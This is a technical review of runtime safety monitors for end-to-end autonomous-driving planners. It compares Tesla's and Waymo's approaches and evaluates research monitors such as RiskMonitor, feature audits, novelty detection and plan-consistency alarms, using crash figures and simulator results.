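Elluswamy (2025), Tesla's AI chief, conceded in his October talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* that the company's earlier modular software was much easier to debug. Tesla dropped it mainly because engineers could not write down what people want from a driver. A car approaching an obstacle can brake early and gently or late and hard, and the right choice varies with speed and situation. In one of his examples, a Tesla moves into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. The choice is obvious to a person because the lane is empty and the view is clear, but it is hard to express as separate penalties for puddles and oncoming lanes.

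He also argued that the interface between perception and planning loses critical information, especially about uncertainty, and that a single network has a more predictable computing time. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, a February talk, Elluswamy (2026) illustrated this loss with a car waiting for chickens to cross the road. The chickens' leg movements are a useful cue, but he doubted that anyone should build a chicken leg detector to pass that cue to the planner.

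Elluswamy makes these arguments against modular driving, but they are also relevant to monitors. A monitor with a fixed rule against entering the oncoming lane would reject the puddle manoeuvre. But a monitor only has to detect plans that are likely to end in a crash, and people disagree much less about those than about how early a comfortable driver would brake.

The argument about lost information is harder to answer, because a monitor that reads an object list loses the same information as a planner that reads one. In another of Elluswamy's examples, the car ahead loses control on a highway. The Tesla starts to brake at about 4 m/s² while the other car is still sliding away from the Tesla's lane, before it hits the barrier and bounces back. A monitor that extended the other car's current path would have predicted no collision, so it would have approved a plan to continue at full speed.

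### What Tesla does with decoded outputs

Elluswamy said in October 2025 that Tesla's driving network no longer performs explicit perception as a step towards the plan. But the model isn't strictly perception-free, because engineers can prompt it to output occupancy, objects, traffic lights, signs and road boundaries, or to explain a decision in plain language. He said these outputs help engineers interpret the model and give "some guarantees" about the safety of the whole system, but that only the control actions ultimately matter in the car and everything else is auxiliary.

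In February 2026, Elluswamy said that Tesla can attach such outputs during training and detach them when the car drives, or keep them only for debugging. One reason to detach them is that the network issues a control command 36 times a second and cannot write out long reasoning for each. In his June 2026 talk of the same title, he described the outputs as reasoning traces that help produce the right action. If the car tries to drive around cones into a closed road, engineers can check whether the model had recognised the closure.

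Elluswamy does not say in any of the three talks that the car compares its plan with the decoded objects, or that a mismatch can stop the plan. A reasoning trace may influence the action the network produces, but it is not a check that can veto that action. Tesla may have such a check that he didn't mention. He brings up the company's active safety features only in comparisons with manual driving, and doesn't say whether they can override the network.

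The only runtime check Elluswamy describes is between the two chips in each car, which run copies of the same neural networks. He said that the copies cross-check each other and that one chip can drive if the other fails. Like Waymo's paired computers, this guards against hardware faults. But two copies of a network that receive equivalent camera images will tend to miss the same pedestrian, and their agreement would then not be evidence that the road is clear.

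Even if Tesla checked plans against decoded objects, both would come from the same network and the same kind of sensor, so the check would have the same blind spot as one that relies on PARA-Drive's heads. Waymo's cars also carry lidar and radar, which could be a starting point for a separate check.

Understanding AI argues that the two companies' designs differ less than either likes to admit, since Waymo's model without the sensor fusion encoder would look much like Tesla's. That may well be true of driving ability, but the encoder is the important difference for monitoring because it outputs detected objects while the car drives. Understanding AI also points to a diagram from Wayve, a British company that also advocates end-to-end driving, that includes a "safety expert sub-system," but it could find no details about the sub-system.

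### What the crash figures measure

In December 2025, after well over 100 million driverless miles, Waymo reported more than a tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. By September 2026, the company's figure was 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). These results are substantial, but they reflect the whole system, including the sensors, maps, planner and choice of where to operate, so they do not show how much the validation layer contributes.

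Excluding crashes that other drivers cause, the crash rate is roughly the rate at which the planner proposes dangerous trajectories multiplied by the share of them that the monitor misses. Suppose one planner proposes a trajectory that would cause a crash every 10,000 miles, and its monitor catches 99% of them. Another does so every 500,000 miles, and its monitor catches half. Both cars crash once per million miles, despite the large difference in monitor quality.

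Tesla's public figures are weaker evidence even about the whole system. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reported a claim the company made in July, which depends heavily on what counts as notable. Even if there were no incidents in those 380,000 miles, the true rate could, at 95% confidence, be as high as one every 127,000 miles. The record therefore can't establish much about serious crashes, which are far rarer than that even among human drivers. In November, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reported eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's Cybercab service. Without the miles driven and the cause of each crash, that count doesn't establish how safe the system is either.

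Elluswamy also cites more than 10 billion miles on which Tesla's Full Self-Driving software was twice as safe as manual driving. On nearly all of those miles, a human driver, the most capable monitor in the car, was supervising and could take over, so the figure reflects the safety of the software and the driver together.

The mix of roads can also shift such averages. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a commentary critical of Tesla, notes that the share of non-highway miles in the company's safety reports rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. If crashes were three times as frequent per mile on those roads, this change alone would raise the overall crash rate by 7%.

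Single incidents are just as hard to attribute. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), a passenger said his Waymo drove through the cones of a construction zone near San Francisco and then sped up. Only Waymo's logs could show whether the validation layer had no information about the cones, judged the trajectory acceptable, or rejected it when the car had no better option.

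A direct test would run the same closed-loop simulations with the validation layer on and off, and count the crashes it prevents and the needless stops it causes. Waymo already simulates tens of billions of miles, so it could probably run this comparison, but it doesn't report one in either of its accounts. Tesla also has a simulator, which uses a neural network to generate video for all eight cameras. Elluswamy said Tesla can use explicit collision checks there to penalise bad driving. The same setup could show whether a check on decoded objects would have stopped the plans that led to simulated collisions.

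## RiskMonitor: estimating collision risk from a planner's internal features

*CATPlan* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a research monitor, called RiskMonitor in later versions of the paper. It is a small network that reads a planner's internal features and estimates the risk that the planned trajectory leads to a collision. Crash rates with the monitor on and off have now been compared in a simulator. Waymo and Tesla have not published such a comparison for their runtime checks. The latest version of the paper revises many of the earlier figures, some of them heavily.

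An audit by Advani and colleagues raises the more basic question of whether a monitor needs the internal features at all, since the car's speed and planned path may predict failures just as well.

### Predicting the collision loss

During training, a planner such as UniAD receives a penalty, called a loss, for each kind of error. The imitation loss grows as the plan moves away from the human driver's path. The collision loss is positive when the plan brings the car too close to a place where another road user actually went. Calculating it requires other road users' future positions, which are available in a recording but not while the car is driving.

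Loss prediction replaces the missing calculation with an estimate. Xiong and colleagues freeze the planner, run it on recorded drives and save its internal features. They calculate the collision loss of each plan from the recording and label the frame positive if the loss is above zero. They then train a small network to predict the label from the saved features. On the road, this network reads the features that the planner has just computed and outputs

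r = P(L > 0 | h),

where h stands for the features and L for the collision loss of the current plan. The planner's weights never change, so it plans exactly as it did before.

The network predicts only whether the loss is positive, because the size of the loss doesn't depend on speed and so doesn't indicate how severe a collision would be. The loss includes a safety margin of 1 m, so a plan that passes a parked car at 80 cm counts as a collision. Between 7.4% and 8.1% of the plans on the nuScenes validation drives count as collisions, depending on the planner, though most of them would not cause a crash.

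RiskMonitor-T, the version that uses only tokens, takes the planner's planning token and motion tokens as input. The planning token is a vector from which the planner decodes its trajectory, and each motion token is a vector from which it predicts how one road user will move. An attention layer weighs the motion tokens by their relevance to the planning token and combines the two, and a few more layers turn the result into a collision risk between 0 and 1. RiskMonitor-T has to learn from examples which combinations of vectors mean that two paths will cross.

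RiskMonitor-G also receives geometric inputs, in the form of 119 numbers per road user decoded from the planner's outputs. Most are distances between the car's planned position and the road user's predicted position, at six moments over the next three seconds and for six possible futures. The rest describe how likely each future is and the road user's size, heading, class and current position. If the plan puts the car 30 m ahead after two seconds and a cyclist is likely to be 31 m ahead at that moment, RiskMonitor-G receives the 1 m difference as an input. It is a hybrid because it uses internal features but also needs decoded objects and predictions, which a perception-free model lacks.

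### Results on recorded drives

Xiong and colleagues tested both versions on UniAD, VAD and two other planners, GenAD and SparseDrive. RiskMonitor-G reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.91 on all four. With a threshold that catches half of the positive frames, its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) ranged from 46.5% to 63.1%, and was highest on UniAD. There, it catches about 188 of 376 positive frames and raises about 110 false alarms. RiskMonitor-T would raise about 370 false alarms to catch the same number.

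The geometry accounts for most of this difference. Adding it to UniAD's tokens raised average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, by 17 percentage points. An extra output that estimates the risk from each road user separately added another 9 points.

The most informative baseline is a simple rule that uses no internal features. It places every detected road user on its most likely predicted path and flags the plan if the car would come too close to any of them. Xiong and colleagues found no significant difference in average precision between this rule and RiskMonitor-T on any of the four planners. The rule is precise when it raises an alarm, but it flags only 45% to 61% of the positive frames and gives the rest a risk of zero. RiskMonitor-T can still rank these missed frames, which gives it a clearly higher AUROC on three planners. RiskMonitor-G beats the rule on AUROC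 for all four planners and on average precision for all except SparseDrive.

An earlier version of the paper reported an AUROC of 0.54 for the same kind of rule on UniAD, barely above chance, and concluded that object-level outputs were not enough to estimate collision risk. In the latest version, the rule reaches about 0.79. The group now checks, for each planner, that predicted and planned positions use the same time and coordinate frame, and that the rule reproduces the label when given the true future positions. A half-second mismatch would misplace a car moving at 15 m/s by 7.5 m, so such errors could easily have made the rule look useless.

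Between 10.6% and 20.7% of the positive frames involve an object that the planner did not detect. Xiong and colleagues set each monitor to raise false alarms in 10% of safe frames and counted how many of the frames with undetected objects it caught. With SparseDrive, RiskMonitor-G caught 78%, a slightly higher share than for detected objects. With UniAD it caught 7 of 40, because UniAD passes only the objects it tracks to its later stages. UniAD also produces no motion token when it tracks no vehicle, so the group had to exclude 1,369 of its 6,019 frames, which would include any frame with an undetected truck on an otherwise empty road.

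The group takes the results on the other planners as evidence that the tokens carry information about undetected objects. This is possible because those planners keep many low-confidence candidates that a detector would normally discard. But a monitor may also assign high risk to a frame because the car is moving fast through a crowded junction, even if the tokens carry no information about the object it is about to hit. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to remove the object and see whether the estimated risk falls.

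Scoring individual frames also makes RiskMonitor-G look better than a passenger would find it. One dangerous situation produces several positive frames in a row, so Xiong and colleagues grouped consecutive frames into episodes. RiskMonitor-G catches 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes when the threshold allows one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% when it allows one every 30 seconds.

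### Braking in the simulator

To test whether the alarms would prevent collisions, the group connected the monitors to the brakes in a closed-loop simulator. The simulator, described in *NeuroNCAP* (2024), uses a neural renderer to turn 14 nuScenes sequences into photorealistic scenes. Its designers manually add a vehicle that is stationary in the car's path, approaches head-on or comes from the side.

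Xiong and colleagues ran UniAD 1,000 times with each monitor and 1,000 times without one. They left on UniAD's own extra step, which bends the trajectory away from predicted obstacles. They had trained each monitor on other scenes and set its alarm threshold using scenes left out of that training. At the first alarm, the car began braking at up to 6 m/s² and continued until the run ended.

| Collision rate in NeuroNCAP | No monitor | Simple rule | RiskMonitor-T | RiskMonitor-G |
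|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Vehicle from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

Braking on RiskMonitor-G's alarms cut UniAD's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%, and braking on RiskMonitor-T's cut it to 26.5%. This difference is small for a test built on 14 scenes, and RiskMonitor-T did better against oncoming vehicles. The simple rule achieved about three quarters of RiskMonitor-G's improvement, so a large part of the benefit comes from braking when the planner's outputs contradict each other. The learned monitors were most useful against oncoming vehicles, where the rule hardly helped. Even there, about half the runs ended in a collision, because a stopped car is still in the oncoming vehicle's path.

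The rule works so well in this simulator because the planners usually detect the vehicle they hit. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) examined collisions in NeuroNCAP. Another planner, DiffusionDrive, had reliably detected the other vehicle but failed to avoid it in 95.9% of its collisions. The figure for SparseDrive was 95.8%. In one of Xiong and colleagues' examples, UniAD likewise detects a vehicle coming from the side but still plans to drive straight on.

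Few collisions in NeuroNCAP involve vehicles the planner failed to detect, so it mainly tests whether a monitor detects that the planner did not respond to a known hazard. In one collision with an undetected vehicle, UniAD missed a bus directly ahead and RiskMonitor-T raised no alarm.

Developers can also correct the planner itself. Seyam and colleagues generated 50 dangerous scenes aimed at each planner's weaknesses and retrained only the planning head on them. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2%, and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%. If planners improve this way, they will ignore fewer of the hazards they detect. Collisions with undetected objects, where RiskMonitor is weakest on UniAD, will then probably make up a larger share of those that remain.

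### Why precision would fall on ordinary roads

In the NeuroNCAP data that Xiong and colleagues used to test classification, 50.4% of the frames are positive. When RiskMonitor-G catches half of the positives, its precision is 95.0% there, compared with 63.1% for the same planner on nuScenes, even though it is slightly worse at telling dangerous plans from safe ones in the simulator (an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.90 on nuScenes).

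The difference comes from the mix of frames. If a share p of all frames is dangerous, and the monitor raises an alarm in a share t of the dangerous frames and a share f of the safe ones, then

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

On nuScenes, p is 8.1% for UniAD. If the monitor catches half the positives (t = 50%) with a precision of 63.1%, f must be about 2.6%. If t and f stay the same but p is 50.4%, the formula gives a precision of 95%, almost exactly the precision measured in the simulator.

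Safety-critical interactions are rare in ordinary driving. Seyam and colleagues cite an estimate that they take up less than 0.03% of real driving time.

| Setting | Dangerous frames | Precision when the monitor catches half of them |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroNCAP | 50.4% | 95% |
| nuScenes, with UniAD | 8.1% | 63% |
| Ordinary driving, if t and f stay the same | 0.03% | 0.6% |

The last row corresponds to about 170 false alarms for every correct one. This ratio is only a rough guide, because a quiet motorway might produce fewer false alarms than the busy city streets in nuScenes, and a frame counted as positive on nuScenes need not be a safety-critical interaction. But with dangerous frames this rare, bringing precision back to 50% would require the monitor to raise false alarms in no more than 0.015% of safe frames, about 170 times less often than it does now.

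A false alarm can cause a rear-end collision if the car responds by braking to a standstill. From 15 m/s, a car braking at 6 m/s² stops in 2.5 seconds. A driver 20 m behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 22.5 m before braking, and would hit the car even with equally good brakes. At one false alarm every two minutes, a half-hour trip would include 15 such stops. NeuroNCAP doesn't penalise them, because every scene contains a real hazard and the collision rate doesn't measure needless braking. Xiong and colleagues call the braking policy a proof of concept and don't claim that it is ready for the road.

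The RiskMonitor paper suggests decelerating less when the estimated risk is lower. A car could also respond to a moderate risk by only slowing slightly or increasing its following distance, and brake hard only when another sensor confirms the alarm. Both responses make false alarms less disruptive, but they also leave less room to stop when the alarm is correct.

Engineers can set the threshold to limit both false alarms and missed failures. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for robot arms in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, using a monitor that reads the internal features of a VLA model. They chose its threshold on a separate set of episodes so that, with high probability, the false-alarm rate stays below one limit and the share of failures caught before they happen stays above another. Both limits held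 in every run where the method found a suitable threshold. On tasks new to the monitor, the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of runs.

The drop matters for cars, which constantly enter new streets. Xiong and colleagues found that planner tokens from the same driving sequence tend to cluster, so a threshold that works on one set of streets may not work on another. The nuScenes validation drives also total only 50 minutes, which is too little data to establish a useful limit on the false-alarm rate. Even a monitor that raised no false alarms would need three hours of driving to demonstrate, at 95% confidence, a rate below one per hour.

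### What internal features add to speed and path

A network that predicts failure from internal features may be relying on information that is also available outside the model. In their September 2026 audit, Advani and colleagues tested this on VAD by giving monitors different information about the same frames. One monitor used VAD's planning features, a vector of 512 numbers. Another used only 24 numbers: nine for the car's own motion, three for the navigation command and twelve for the six planned positions. A third used both sets. If the internal features contained useful information beyond those 24 numbers, the third monitor should have outperformed the second.

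It did not do so for any definition of failure on which the group tried it:

| Failure to predict | Planning features | Motion, command and plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the human path over 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Sideways error over 1 m after 3 seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final heading off by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Contact with the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
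| Less than 1 m from a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | no result |

The values are AUROCs. None of the differences between the last two columns is large enough to rule out chance. A more elaborate combination, in which a second network used the planning features to correct the first monitor's errors, also gave no improvement distinguishable from chance.

A different baseline could easily have led to the opposite conclusion. When Advani and colleagues counted either a large deviation or a collision as failure, the planning features scored 0.844, compared with 0.815 for the planned path and command and 0.753 for the car's motion and command. A study that used either of these baselines would have found that internal access helps. But path, motion and command together scored 0.900. The combination may be so effective because it reveals mismatches between the car's motion and its plan,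 for example when a car moving at 15 m/s has a plan that covers only 20 m in the next three seconds.

High values in the table do not always indicate a good monitor. The navigation command alone predicts heading errors with an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Among strongly curved paths, where most heading errors occur, every monitor was close to chance, because the monitors had mostly learned to recognise turns.

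A plan's distance from the human path is also a poor proxy for danger. At three seconds, 79% of VAD's plans were more than 1 m too far ahead or behind, while 31.5% were more than 1 m off to the side, so much of the error comes from differences in speed. A plan that slows down earlier than the human did can be safe. In closed-loop simulation, *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) found that plans by the driving model VaVAM were closer to the human path in episodes that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 m away) than in episodes it completed (2.0 m).

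For near misses, the most relevant of the five definitions, Advani and colleagues also tried a network that reads VAD's tokens for 32 road users, which is closer to RiskMonitor-T. It scored 0.697, no better than the two monitors in the table. They did not report a combined monitor for near misses, so it is least certain for this definition whether internal features add anything to speed and path.

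### Novelty detection

Unlike RiskMonitor and the audit's probes, novelty detection doesn't need labelled failures. It assumes that a network is more likely to fail when a scene looks unlike its training data. Engineers record the network's internal features on training drives and fit a probability distribution to them, usually a mixture of many Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. On the road, the monitor raises an alarm when the current features are very improbable under the fitted distribution.

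This hardly worked on VAD. Features from the front camera predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.500, which is chance, and BEV features reached 0.526. One reason is that most of VAD's failures occur in ordinary scenes. On a street like hundreds in the training data, a plan can be 2 m from the human path just because the human drove faster. An unusual building may also make the features improbable without affecting the plan.

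The features were also very coarse, because Advani and colleagues averaged each BEV feature over the whole grid. If a pedestrian strongly affects 4 cells in a grid of 10,000, the average changes by only 0.04% of the change in those cells, which normal variation between streets would easily hide. A detector with finer features might still notice an unusual object in the road. The test also used validation drives from the same dataset as the training drives, so it doesn't show how well novelty detection would work in snow or in a new country.

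The method works better when failures tend to occur in unusual scenes. In the same audit, novelty in BEV features predicted the errors of LaneSegNet, a lane-mapping network, with an AUROC of 0.729. Here the group averaged the features separately over each quarter of the grid. But a monitor that used only LaneSegNet's predicted lanes reached 0.825, and adding internal features again brought no clear gain.

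*Forecasting the Past* (2026) reports a more favourable case. Its method trains a network to reconstruct the last few steps of a trajectory, then computes a novelty score from the gradients in the network's last layer. The score roughly measures how much that layer would have to change to fit the new data. In a simple traffic simulator, it distinguished drives that ended in a crash from normal ones a second before impact. It was most accurate in merging scenes, where driving before a crash looked clearly different from normal driving. There may be no such difference when a planner continues steadily towards a pedestrian.

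### Reconciling the two papers

Xiong and colleagues conclude that a planner's intermediate outputs contain useful information about collision risk, while the audit finds no demonstrated benefit from using internal features. The two results are compatible because the papers compare against different baselines.

The audit's baseline uses the car's speed and path but no information about other road users, which probably explains why it reaches only 0.70 for near misses. Xiong and colleagues' rule uses the decoded road users and the planned path, but not the navigation command or the car's acceleration. Neither paper reports training a monitor on everything visible from outside the planner, including the predicted road users, and then testing whether internal features improve it.

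The RiskMonitor-G ablation starts with tokens and adds geometry, so it shows that geometry helps a monitor that already has tokens. Measuring what tokens add to geometry would require training the same network on geometry alone and then adding the tokens. RiskMonitor-G beats the simple rule, but unlike the rule, it uses tokens and is a trained network, so the comparison cannot show which of these explains the improvement.

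The absolute numbers in the two papers are hard to compare. On VAD, RiskMonitor-T reaches an AUROC of 0.86 for collisions with detected road users, above the audit's 0.70. Both papers use a distance of 1 m, but Xiong and colleagues label 7.7% of VAD's frames as positive and the audit labels 12.8%, so the two definitions must differ in other ways. RiskMonitor-T also reads the tokens of 100 road users instead of 32 and averages four separately trained networks.

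Both papers support giving a monitor the predicted positions of other road users. If a planner decodes these positions, the sensible first step is to check the plan against them, then add a trained network if it performs better. The audit's monitor evaluates one plan at a time, so comparing successive plans might add information without requiring access to the planner's internals.

### Planners without motion tokens

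RiskMonitor depends on motion tokens, which UniAD, VAD and similar planners have because their training includes predicting the paths of other road users. The 64 scene tokens of a perception-free model such as NTR do not represent individual road users. On such a model, RiskMonitor-G cannot run because there is no geometry to read, and RiskMonitor-T loses one of its two inputs.

As a baseline, Xiong and colleagues trained a small network on the planning token alone, though they did not test a perception-free model. RiskMonitor-T was significantly better than this baseline on VAD, GenAD and SparseDrive, but not on UniAD. In NeuroNCAP, the planning token alone reached an AUROC of 0.64, with an uncertainty range of 0.41 to 0.79, so it may be no better than chance. RiskMonitor-T reached 0.78 and RiskMonitor-G reached 0.87. Similarly, in the audit, VAD's planning features predicted near misses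 no better than speed and path did. An engineer who has only a planning token may therefore gain little by reading it.

Loss prediction does not require motion tokens, because the small network could take any features as input, including a BEV grid or NTR's 64 scene tokens. An earlier version of the RiskMonitor paper reported an AUROC of 0.799 using only UniAD's BEV features, almost the same as the 0.803 for planning and motion tokens together. However, that experiment used the older evaluation, and UniAD's BEV features were trained for detecting and tracking objects. Features that were not trained to represent objects explicitly might be much less informative.

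DrivoR, the planner on which NTR builds, already estimates collision risk when it scores its candidate trajectories. A separate monitor using the same scene tokens would largely repeat this calculation and miss the same hazards. The planner's score for the chosen trajectory also tends to be too favourable, because a planner choosing among 64 imperfect estimates is more likely to pick a trajectory whose risk it has underestimated. A monitor trained only on trajectories that the planner chose could learn to correct this bias, even without new information about the scene.

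Robot research gives some reason to expect useful signals in features without object tokens. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear probe on the internal features of a VLA model that controls a robot arm. The probe estimates how much of the task remains, and a monitor raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind the usual schedule. Training requires only successful examples. In simulation, the monitor separated failed from successful attempts with an AUROC of 0.909 on familiar tasks and 0.900 on tasks it had not trained on. Two novelty detectors that used only camera images scored 0.87 and 0.88 on familiar tasks, but about 0.66 on new ones. The better of two monitors that used only the robot's planned actions scored 0.79 on familiar tasks and 0.84 on new ones.

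Internal features seem to generalise better than externally visible signals here, but the comparison has a gap like the one the audit found in driving. The alarm score rises with elapsed time unless the probe detects progress, and failed attempts probably last longer because the robot never finishes. Elapsed time alone would therefore be an important baseline, but Bhardwaj and colleagues do not include it. The alarms also came late. With false alarms limited to 5%, the probe had caught 19% of failures halfway through an episode and 64% by the end.

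Progress doesn't reliably indicate danger on the road. A car driving towards a pedestrian at a steady 15 m/s makes normal progress until it hits them. A driving monitor would have to predict collisions or near misses instead, and to train it, engineers would need recordings that show where other road users went. Developers who gave up perception labels because of their cost would need some again for the monitor, although a simulator can supply them automatically and a small network may need far fewer than a planner. They would also have to retrain the monitor whenever they retrained the planner, because new weights change what the internal features mean. A checker such as Argus, which compares the plan with surrounding traffic and can take over control, doesn't depend on those features in the same way.

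## Comparing each planned trajectory with the one before it

Successive plans from the same model can contradict each other. A monitor needs only the planned trajectories and a record of how the car has moved to detect this, so the check also works on models that expose no perception output. Advani and colleagues found that monitors using only a model's outputs and the car's motion can predict failures well on VAD, but their monitors used a single plan at a time.

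A planner usually replaces a plan long before the car has finished driving it, so most of the old plan overlaps with the new one. Each plan gives positions relative to where the car was when the planner produced it, so the monitor first has to allow for the car's own movement. If the car has since moved by d and changed its heading, a point p in the previous plan becomes

p′ = R(p − d),

where R is a rotation that reverses the change in heading. The monitor then pairs each moved point with the new plan's point for the same moment and averages the distances.

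Suppose a car is driving straight ahead at 15 m/s and plans to keep that speed for two seconds. Half a second later, when the car has advanced 7.5 m, a new plan brakes at 6 m/s². Three of the old plan's four points still lie in the future:

| Time from now | Old plan, original position | Old plan, moved | New plan | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 15 m | 7.5 m | 6.75 m | 0.75 m |
| 1.0 s | 22.5 m | 15 m | 12 m | 3 m |
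| 1.5 s | 30 m | 22.5 m | 15.75 m | 6.75 m |

The average distance is 3.5 m, and it would be zero if the new plan had kept the old speed. Without the correction for the car's movement, two identical plans would appear 7.5 m apart. Correcting for rotation also matters, because a 1° error in the car's heading shifts a point 22.5 m ahead by about 0.4 m to the side.

### Predicting disengagements of test cars

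The idea of predicting a self-driving car's failures by comparing each planned trajectory with the one before it goes back to Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*. They collected more than 2,600 disengagements, moments when a person had to take over from the automated system, from over six months of BMW test drives. Kuhn's dissertation, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), gives a fuller account. If a planner has no good way past an obstacle, it may plan a different manoeuvre at every step while the car is still driving straight, so the plans can reveal the problem before the car's motion does.

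Kuhn took the ten seconds before each disengagement and an equal number of ten-second sequences of uninterrupted driving. The cars planned ten times a second, and each plan contained 30 positions for the next three seconds. An LSTM, a neural network for sequences, received 30 successive plans and estimated the probability that they came from a sequence ending in a disengagement. On test sequences it was right 79.6% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.872. It could warn at most seven seconds ahead, because the recordings were ten seconds long and the network needed the first three seconds as input.

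The result doesn't show how much of the signal came from contradictions between plans, because the network could use anything in the trajectories. Plans before a disengagement also differed in shape. Their average curvature, measured as an angle, was above 45° in the last four seconds, compared with about 25° in normal driving, and they were shorter, at 30.9 m compared with 34.2 m. The network may therefore have partly learned to recognise slow, tight manoeuvres. A simpler classifier that used only the curvature and length of one plan reached an AUROC of 0.719, and an LSTM that followed those two values over time reached 0.779. None of Kuhn's baselines used only the distance between successive plans.

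The car's actual motion was almost as informative as its plans. A network that read speed, steering angle, acceleration and rate of turn reached 0.852. The plans were more useful when the disengagement was at least three seconds away, and the motion was slightly more useful closer to it, which fits the idea that problems appear in the plans first. But when Kuhn added the plans to a monitor that already used motion and camera images, accuracy rose only from 88.2% to 89.1%.

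Half of Kuhn's test sequences ended in a disengagement, so precision would be much lower on ordinary roads, as with RiskMonitor. Disengagement is also a broader category than collision, since it can happen when a car merely abandons a lane change.

### Consistency as a goal for planners

Most later work on driving has used consistency to improve plans rather than to raise alarms. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and Luo, 2025) introduced MomAD, a planner that takes its previous plan into account. MomAD generates 18 candidate trajectories, six for each of the commands left, right and straight. After moving the plans into a common frame, it finds the candidate with the smallest Hausdorff distance to the previous plan. The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between any point on one path and the nearest point on the other. MomAD then combines that candidate's internal features with those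 of earlier plans, generates a new set of trajectories and chooses the one with the highest score.

The group also proposed Trajectory Prediction Consistency (TPC), the root mean square distance between successive plans over the time they share. A lower value means steadier plans. On 680 nuScenes frames from scenes with turns, MomAD had a TPC of 0.63 m and a collision rate of 0.32%, compared with 0.79 m and 0.40% for SparseDrive, the planner it builds on. On the whole validation set, MomAD's TPC was only slightly lower than SparseDrive's (0.54 m compared with 0.57 m), and its collision rate was slightly higher (0.09% compared with 0.08%). In closed-loop simulation on Bench2Drive, MomAD successfully completed 18.1% of the 220 routes and SparseDrive 16.7%, a difference of about three routes.

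TPC is an average over a whole dataset, and MomAD has no threshold above which the car would reject a plan. Researchers still use TPC to rank planners. *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026), for example, reports a TPC of 1.04 m over four seconds, compared with 1.19 m for MomAD. Such rankings penalize every change of plan, including those that prevent a collision.

### Consistency as an alarm in simulation

Liang, Lou and colleagues tested the alarm more directly in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (October 2026). They ran three end-to-end models on Bench2Drive and tried to predict failures up to two seconds ahead. Failures included collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and leaving the route. One baseline, inspired by MomAD, computed a risk score from changes in the model's recent plans and control commands. Another, TRFD, compared the plan's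 cost under the expected traffic with its cost under alternative predictions.

Liang and colleagues set each threshold so that no more than 5% of safe frames raised an alarm, then counted how many failures had at least one alarm in the two seconds before them:

| Model | AUROC, consistency | Failures with a warning | AUROC, TRFD | Failures with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.715 | 51% | 0.496 | 32% |
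| UniAD | 0.751 | 57% | 0.520 | 49% |
| VAD | 0.810 | 72% | 0.639 | 67% |

The AUROCs show that changes in plans and commands help predict failures. The shares of failures preceded by an alarm overstate how well the monitors work, because two seconds contain up to 40 simulator steps, which gives even a poor monitor many chances to raise an alarm at the right time by accident. On DriveTransformer, for example, TRFD was no better than chance, yet an alarm preceded almost a third of the failures.

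The warnings were also short. The average warning time for the consistency score was between 0.63 and 1.16 seconds, counting missed failures as zero, which works out to about 1.3 to 1.6 seconds for the failures that did have a warning. A car that starts braking at 6 m/s² with 1.3 seconds left slows from 15 m/s to about 7 m/s, which makes a collision much less severe but may not prevent it. Liang and colleagues did not connect the alarms to the brakes. They also ignored alarms more than two seconds before a failure, so these figures may leave out some useful earlier warnings.

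The paper's own monitor, a small probe that reads the models' internal features, had higher AUROCs than plan consistency, between 0.833 and 0.868. UniAD was the only model on which the probe clearly increased the share of failures with a warning, to 73%. Plan consistency is therefore a reasonable starting point when a monitor cannot read a model's internal features.

### Comparing sets of possible trajectories

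If a planner samples trajectories at random from a distribution, the distance between two single plans can be misleading. Suppose a van blocks the lane and the distribution gives equal probability to passing it and waiting behind it. One sampled plan may pass the van and the next may wait, even though neither the scene nor the distribution has changed.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, solved this problem for robots with a method called STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency). At each step, the monitor draws many action sequences from the model. It keeps the parts that overlap in time with the previous step's samples and measures how far apart the two sets are as distributions. One suitable measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For sets A and B, its square is

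MMD² = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2S(A, B),

where S is the average similarity between a member of one set and a member of the other. In the example of the van, let two trajectories have similarity 1 if they make the same choice and 0 if they don't. If a share p of the old samples and a share q of the new ones pass the van, the formula reduces to 2(p − q)². When half the samples pass in both steps, the result is zero, even though individual samples differ. When the share drops from a half to none, it is 0.5.

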